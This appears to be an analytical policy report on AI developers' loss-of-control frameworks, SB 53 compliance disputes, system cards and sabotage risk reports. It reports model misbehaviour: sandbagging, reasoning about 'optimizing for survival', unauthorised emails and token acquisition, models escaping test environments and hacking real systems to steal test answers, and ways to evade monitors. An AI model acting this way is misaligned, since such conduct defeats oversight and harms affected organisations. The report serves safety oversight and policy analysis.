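| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of experts | Deceives in narrow situations after heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many forms of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

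The third tier is close to the higher of Google's two existing levels for a model that might undermine human control. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

All three tiers rest on capability alone. OpenAI's examples concern what a model can do "when instructed" or "if incentivized to do so".

The Preparedness Framework gives propensity more weight in that it defines two of its research categories, deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, as matters of both "ability and propensity", although neither has a threshold. OpenAI later wrote tiers for this kind of behaviour that cover only ability. OpenAI does not explain the choice, but the Code makes propensities optional in tiers.

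OpenAI also does not tie specific safeguards to each loss-of-control tier. For example, it describes what a tier 2 model would be able to do, but not which extra protections it would add for such a model. The measures it does describe are general, such as monitoring after release and restricting a model's access to outside networks. The network restriction appears under the Code's heading of "insider threats".

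### Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Google updated its existing framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 had two illustrative levels for a model's ability to undermine human control. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.1 has one level for stealth and situational awareness, in a class that indicates "significant but not severe harm". Google considers propensities when it identifies risks, but the level depends on capability.

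The change of class could affect whether a model needs a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The institute reports that Google adds a safety case to its safeguards when a model reaches one of the levels for severe harm. On that description, a model that reached only the stealth level would not need one.

Meta made the largest change to its risk categories. Its July 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, published on 7 April 2026 as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, adds loss of control. If a law prompted the change, it was more likely SB 53, because Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta may also have been responding to its own research or to other companies, since it describes loss of control as a new field that needs continuing study.

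Meta's method considers both a model's abilities and its propensities. Meta first checks whether the model has the minimum abilities needed to contribute substantially to a particular threat. If so, it tests the model on complex, realistic tasks and considers its propensities before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This order saves effort because Meta doesn't have to study the propensities of a model that is too weak to do harm. The second step also lets Meta distinguish between models once all of them pass the first. However, the framework only covers outcomes whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so it might not cover a gradual loss of control.

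xAI was still using its August 2025 framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Because its only threshold for loss of control was the limit on lying in the MASK test, xAI is the one company here whose threshold rests on propensity alone.

At the end of 2025, Microsoft and Amazon had related categories but none for loss of control, according to METR. In Microsoft's category, "advanced autonomy", a model reaches the high level if it can complete several days' worth of varied human work on its own, and the critical level if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Amazon has a threshold for automated AI research, partly because faster research could produce models that are better at helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Both companies base their thresholds on capability alone. METR made its comparison before SB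 53 took effect, so it does not cover changes either company may have made later to comply.

| Framework | Category for loss of control | Basis of the tier or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compliance framework | New: sabotage and loss of control | Capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3 | New: high-stakes sabotage | Capability and setting; propensity in the argument for safety |
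| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | New: loss of control | Capability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Unchanged: AI self-improvement | Capability |
| Google, version 3.1 | Existing category, with revised levels | Capability |
| Meta, version 2 | New: loss of control | Capability first, then propensity |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unchanged: loss of control | Propensity |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | None: advanced autonomy | Capability |
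| Amazon, December 2025 | None: automated AI research | Capability |

### A legal minimum, or room to retreat

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improved or competition grew. On this view, the compliance framework sets a minimum that a company cannot drop unnoticed, and the voluntary policy can go further.

OpenAI's two frameworks offer some support for this view. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document uses SB 53's much lower figures. In that document, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and makes no exception for what competitors do. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' models if it says so publicly,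 the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs.

This minimum is weak because OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and can rewrite the tiers. But it has to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days, so outsiders would at least know what the company had given up.

The opposite concern is that a company can weaken its voluntary policy more easily once a compliance framework satisfies the law. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy two months after publishing its compliance framework. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In version 3, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

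Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. In other situations, Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

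Anthropic has used its freedom to revise the policy. It replaced version 3.0 after five weeks, on 2 April, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision does not necessarily weaken the policy, but it makes it harder for outsiders to keep track of what the company has promised.

It is harder to show that having two policies caused the retreat. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The institute's index lists only one framework for Google, and OpenAI's exception for competitors dates from April 2025, before the final Code or SB 53. Competition explains all these cases better than having two policies does. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's change even in its legal framework, because a developer may revise that framework if it publishes the change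 and its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway. Having two policies mainly allowed Anthropic to make the change without revising the document it is legally required to follow.

### The summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute published its next AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies, five of which had published frameworks. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The five companies had expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the reviewers found that the new text often did little to constrain decisions.

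One reviewer singled out Anthropic's retreat for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others criticised the lack of clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. Reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", which is fair because xAI had released models that exceeded its own limit on lying.

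Most of the new tiers for loss of control lack numerical thresholds, a shortcoming the reviewers complained about. Terms such as "reliably evade detection" let the company decide how many successful evasions are enough. Having a number is not sufficient either, as xAI's limit on lying shows.

OpenAI's grade does not cover its new tiers. The institute's grading sheets assess the company on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had published the compliance document only six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. In Anthropic's sheets, which cover both of its policies, the institute notes that neither policy sets out steps for discovering new kinds of risk before a model's release, although the Code requires open-ended testing.

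The index also has a separate grade for plans to keep much more advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. The reviewers considered Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's new provisions on loss of control constructive attempts but "entirely inadequate".

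## January to June 2026: the first model reports under SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 has required developers to publish transparency reports since 1 January 2026. A system card can serve as that report, and it may comply with the law even if it never mentions SB 53. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within five days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

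### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic justified the release of Opus 4.6 under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It does not mention SB 53 or the Code in the system card's abstract, contents list or account of the release decision, although it had published its compliance framework seven weeks earlier. The alignment assessment takes up 68 of the card's roughly 210 pages.

For the first time, Anthropic analysed how a model behaved in a pilot with outside users, using conversations those users had agreed to share. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5, which varied with the method of analysis, and no significant unexpected problems. Real conversations are useful evidence because they lack the artificial details that can help a model recognise a test.

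The card also reports misbehaviour that nobody requested. When Anthropic's staff tried the model, it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give a program access to an account or service. In rare cases, Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission in order to finish a task. Better instructions reduced such overreach in coding, but not when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

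Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to repair the software that tested it. A misaligned model could have distorted its own results while doing so. Anthropic thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since Opus 4.6 may have helped repair some of the tests that produced the finding.

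The card counts as new because earlier cards had no study of outside pilot use. Anthropic did not present that study as a response to the EU Code of Practice or SB 53.

### What a sabotage risk report argues

Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 shortly after releasing the model. The report defines sabotage as a model autonomously using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes harm in which a person's bad intentions play the central role. It concludes that the risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible".

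Anthropic supports this conclusion with four claims:

1. Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment of this kind.
4. The model's limited ability to reason invisibly and to carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place.

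The report explains what its test scores imply about risk. For instance, SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than recent models had achieved. Anthropic argues that a model with this level of skill would almost certainly have been caught if it had been hiding a dangerous goal across many tests and monitored sessions.

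That inference is weaker for a model that misbehaves very rarely. In another test, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to misbehave so rarely that the behaviour would not appear in testing but would appear in wider use. Anthropic had no confidence in the result because the testers had failed to get the model to do its best, so the third claim still has a gap for rare misbehaviour.

Anthropic bases the first claim on the wide use of Opus 4.5, which had produced no warning signs of dangerous goals, and on the narrowness of the new model's training tasks. It checked the tasks by asking Opus 4.5 to rate each one from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. The rating failed to run for a few tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. This is a modest check because it relies on one Claude model to judge the training of the next.

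The company had also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made misbehave. An automated auditor identified the problem in 7 of 10 such models on its own. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly underperformed on research, a danger the report considers. In another exercise, the auditor rated all four subtly misaligned models as worse than their ordinary counterparts. The models in both exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6, so misbehavior in a stronger model might be harder to catch.

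Anthropic admits that its case is weaker against what it calls context-dependent misalignment, a dangerous goal that a model adopts only in a few situations. It assumes that Opus 4.6 may have undiscovered tendencies of this kind and relies on safeguards to contain them. Anthropic then assesses eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. In one, the model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. In another, it keeps an unauthorised copy running inside the company. Both would count as loss of control under the Code's definition, though Anthropic classes them as sabotage.

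METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but thought the alignment assessment might be less sensitive than Anthropic believed. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised some tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. By the time of the review in March, the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. METR said it would have been less confident without this evidence, which did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

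### An earlier promise

Anthropic wrote the report to keep a promise it made in the system card for Opus 4.5. Its policy required a case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. As models improved, it became harder to show that they were still below this threshold. Anthropic therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

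Opus 4.6, for example, had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the threshold, so Anthropic based its decision largely on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon afterwards, though some thought much better tools might change this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the release but argued that the process for making such decisions was breaking down. A sabotage report is a reasonable response because it makes the safety case depend less on one uncertain judgement about ability.

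The report resembles the detailed justification that the Code requires in a Model Report, including an account of when the reasoning would fail. For example, Anthropic says that it could not use its good experience with Opus 4.5 to vouch for all future models. Anthropic published the report with some redactions, although the Code did not require it to. It had used the format before, in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which reached nearly the same conclusion. Unlike the pilot, the February report appeared close enough to a release for readers to compare its argument with the system card.

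In its 17 February card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic again explained the release in terms of its Responsible Scaling Policy and included an alignment assessment. The card for the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview refers to SB 53 indirectly. Anthropic says in the abstract that the card covers tests relating to both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Because the two policies share threshold names, one set of tests can serve both. To that extent, the card presents the same kind of reporting under a new label, although Anthropic also published a separate risk update on the model.

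### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions neither SB 53 nor the Code. As in the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the results on scheming come from Apollo Research and appear in a short section on sandbagging. Apollo found a low rate of covert deception, similar to GPT-5's, but OpenAI gives no figure. The model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology or chemistry, even without a goal that would encourage this. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

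OpenAI is more precise about what the model can do. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI model, its best of ten attempts at each task averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It also outperformed human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. However, the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring.

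In the card, OpenAI also repeats the November test of whether a coding model preserves a user's changes, and still describes the test as new. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions 88% of the time, up from 66% and 76% for earlier models.

The new material is about OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI had been monitoring models used by its own staff for five months, and the monitoring system now covered all internal work with its Codex coding tool through standard software. The system checked sessions after they happened, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI said the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment, but it did not report how many sessions it checked or how many raised concerns.

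This section addresses the same danger as SB 53's rule on models that circumvent oversight during internal use. But OpenAI's monitoring dates from about September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed the law, and grew out of earlier work on detecting deception in GPT-5. The law may have influenced OpenAI's decision to describe the monitoring, but is unlikely to be why the monitoring began.

OpenAI's next flagship card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced a pilot method for estimating before release how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI based the method on its own published research. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply. An automated system labelled these replies for relevant behaviour. The method gives a better picture of everyday behaviour than a staged emergency, but it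 cannot fully recreate the tools and settings that users have.

The approach soon produced evidence about whether staged tests can be trusted. According to MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026), the card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model rarely mentioned "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how to satisfy a test or grader, in simulations of ordinary use, but did so more often in evaluation and training tasks.

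### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's main controversy in these months concerned a missing report. On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run new evaluations, and that these supported the decision to release the update.

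Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. That could matter under SB 53, which requires a transparency report by the time of release. The inference is plausible but unproven, and Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such cases.

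The clearest changes at xAI and Meta were in headings and policy. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 has a "loss of control" section, and Meta's April framework has a category of the same name. The framework contains no results from propensity tests.

| Document | Basis or heading given | Evidence on propensity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | Responsible Scaling Policy | First study of outside pilot use | New |
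| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Promise in the Opus 4.5 card | An argument combining tests, training and monitoring | New for a model at release; format from 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview card | Responsible Scaling Policy and compliance framework | Alignment assessment, as in earlier cards | Relabelled in part |
| GPT-5.3-Codex card | Preparedness Framework | Monitoring of internal use, without rates | New |
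| GPT-5.4 Thinking card | OpenAI's own research | Estimates from rewritten user conversations | New |
| Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | Earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro | No new public results at release | Unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 card | "Loss of control" | Section formerly about "concerning propensities" | Relabelled, at least in its heading |

### The accusation against OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it can automate complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three main cybersecurity tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on whole networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's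 chief executive, saying that the model "hits 'high'". OpenAI was more cautious in the model's system card, where it wrote that it could not be certain the model was High but could not rule it out.

OpenAI introduced safeguards against people who might misuse the model for hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. OpenAI did not appear to have added these. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, the group concluded that OpenAI had broken the law.

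OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In its view, a High cybersecurity rating triggers the additional safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

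The company had anticipated the argument in a note in the system card, published with the model. It said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cybersecurity alone was enough. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version.

### Two readings of the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table, with one column describing the risk at each level of ability and the next listing the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model with long-range autonomy that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

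On a plain reading, the wording supports the Midas Project. OpenAI attached one condition to the safeguards, large-scale internal use, and could have added a second. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

The rest of the framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. The framework calls the entries in the safeguards column "guidelines" and says staff should first identify how a risk could arise, then choose protections against it. If a model needs long-range autonomy to undermine OpenAI's controls, protections against that danger would serve little purpose for a model without such autonomy.

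Another table in the framework lists autonomy among subjects for further research. Under its entry, OpenAI may require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in any tracked category. This could mean that both autonomy and a High rating are necessary, as OpenAI argues, or that a High rating alone is enough. The table describes these measures only as potential responses, so it does not settle which reading is correct.

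A third table in the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It lists arguments that the company might use in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the need for the safeguards altogether, OpenAI would have no reason to list that argument.

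An outside commentary published before the dispute also supports the Midas Project's interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The word "probably" suggests that OpenAI's claim of ambiguity was not unreasonable, but the critics' reading fits the text better.

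### How autonomous was GPT-5.3-Codex?

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied instead on tests of related abilities, such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. The spokesperson said that internal expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results.

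Some outside evidence in the card supports OpenAI's position. The security company Irregular tested the model on attacks that involved several stages, changing circumstances and decisions about what to do next, and the model solved none of them. It also failed three of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, including one that required it to evade an intrusion detection system.

Other evidence in the card supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and introduced the model as suitable for long-running tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity problems. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

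The definitions also overlap. OpenAI describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps, without human direction, to bring about a serious threat such as a cyberattack. A model can qualify as High in two ways, one of which is automating cyberattacks from beginning to end. A model that qualifies this way would have most of what OpenAI means by autonomy, though its definition of autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. A model that was only good at finding vulnerabilities could qualify as High without much autonomy.

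OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but accepted that the model fell short of High in autonomy even though its tests were inadequate. The framework allows this because it lets the company make an overall judgement from all the evidence. But if OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

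A developer has an incentive to resolve such doubts in favour of release. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure is greater when there is no agreed test for the ability, as with long-range autonomy. No independent body resolves such disagreements before a release.

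Gallagher suggests following the model used in accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a government regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to specify the best standards. A board of technical experts might answer part of Ball's objection, but it would still have to agree on tests that OpenAI had not managed to develop.

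The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

### The argument returns in July

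In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that Johnston used OpenAI's February defence to criticise the company. The defence had made safeguards against misalignment depend on long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were now that a model clearly had it.

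After the incident, OpenAI could no longer rely on its earlier defense. It was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, so even on its own reading, evidence of long-range autonomy meant that large-scale internal use required the additional safeguards. The incident does not prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and probably less capable model.

Two critics, Calvin and Johnston, also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that the second definition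 left room for argument, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it considered the models Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, under the supervision of its board's safety committee. It also said it would publish a technical report.

The legal position had also changed since February, when Nolan described OpenAI's commitments in the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, Nolan called that framework voluntary. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework between the two articles. The new framework applies relevant parts of the older one, so the older promises may still have some legal force. However, it does not specify safeguards for each loss-of-control tier, which would make a similar accusation harder to prove.

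The first official demands came on 3 August, when the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy rules, but did not mention SB 53. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those of any internal concerns about additional safeguards for testing. They also asked it to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it was able to do so safely.

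Later that month, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

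## July to December 2026: company-wide risk reports, outside review and enforcement

Until the summer of 2026, developers' evidence on loss of control came mostly from staged tests. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security evaluations. Over the following months, the two companies and Google published unusually frank accounts of how their models behave, much of it outside system cards.

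### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is part of the series the company promised in version 3 of its voluntary policy. Its 186 pages cover three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section, which is the most closely related to loss of control, mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release Model 2.

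In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation. A computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). This excludes honest mistakes but includes scheming behind a harmless-looking answer, so the definition covers more than any current test can measure.

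Anthropic then defines risk as the catastrophic harm it should expect from such computations after its safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic mostly argues in words such as "unlikely" rather than in figures. The report's main claims fit into a short table.

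| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Can safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known: the company has reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive: it would appear in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent: it would appear only in narrow situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

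The three quantities in the formula are not independent. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden dangerous goal at 1 in 100, the harm at 1,000 deaths, and the share its monitoring would miss at one tenth. The expected harm is one death. If the monitoring turns out to miss twice as much, the expected harm doubles to two deaths. But the developer may have chosen 1 in 100 because its monitoring had never found such a goal. In that case 1 in 100 was also too low, and the expected harm is more than two deaths.

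Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. It also says that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

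In the report, Anthropic uses propensity evidence to argue that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It combines its alignment assessment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and a review of how it trained the current ones. The eight routes to catastrophe also appeared in the February sabotage report, but Anthropic now tries to show how each piece of evidence affects the total risk. The Claude 5.5 cards still contain the individual results, such as how often a model mentions hidden changes to code when it summarises a training session.

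Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted the rating to reflect its greater uncertainty.

Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating but found several of the arguments for it weak. For example, Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in narrow situations as less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz objected that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case tests would miss behaviour that appears in real use.

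Mowshowitz also doubted that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would notice at least one attempt. But the company had recently run about 141,000 tests in which a model could have had unintended internet access, and it found the three break-ins among them only when events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. This shows that Anthropic can overlook serious behaviour for months, though it doesn't refute the argument, because monitoring of tests may be less thorough than monitoring of everyday internal work.

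Anthropic also admitted in the report that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports, but these disclosures changed his mind because the company did not have to make them.

In one unusual chapter, Claude reviews the risk assessment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this purpose. One concern in the review, which Mowshowitz shares, is that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure will tend to train models that do well on them. This is a good point, but the review offers little reassurance because Mythos 5 is one of the models whose trustworthiness is in question.

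### Incidents during security tests

Anthropic returned to the break-ins in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

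Anthropic had announced three of the cases on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other case as serious.

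The fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system, happened before Anthropic published the model's system card and sabotage report in February. Anthropic did not know about the break-in when it released them. Even a careful alignment assessment can omit the most relevant event if nobody has discovered it.

It is less clear whether the four cases reveal a propensity. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is following instructions. Anthropic took this view in a letter to Congress, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked it back, according to criticism by Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached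 real systems, but not whether Claude would have stopped once it had good reason to think they were real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so a configuration error cannot explain the incident that followed. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This was a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does measure unsanctioned actions with real consequences. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

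AISI published its first account on 4 August. Anthropic had not examined the transcripts when it completed the Risk Report. It published its assessment on 23 October, alongside an independent one. The August rating therefore takes into account that the incident occurred, but not an analysis of why.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the Risk Report, which contained material missing from the public one, and judged whether the evidence in it supported its conclusion. They had no wider access to Anthropic's systems or data.

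Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and methodology after hearing the company's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which much of the Risk Report defends.

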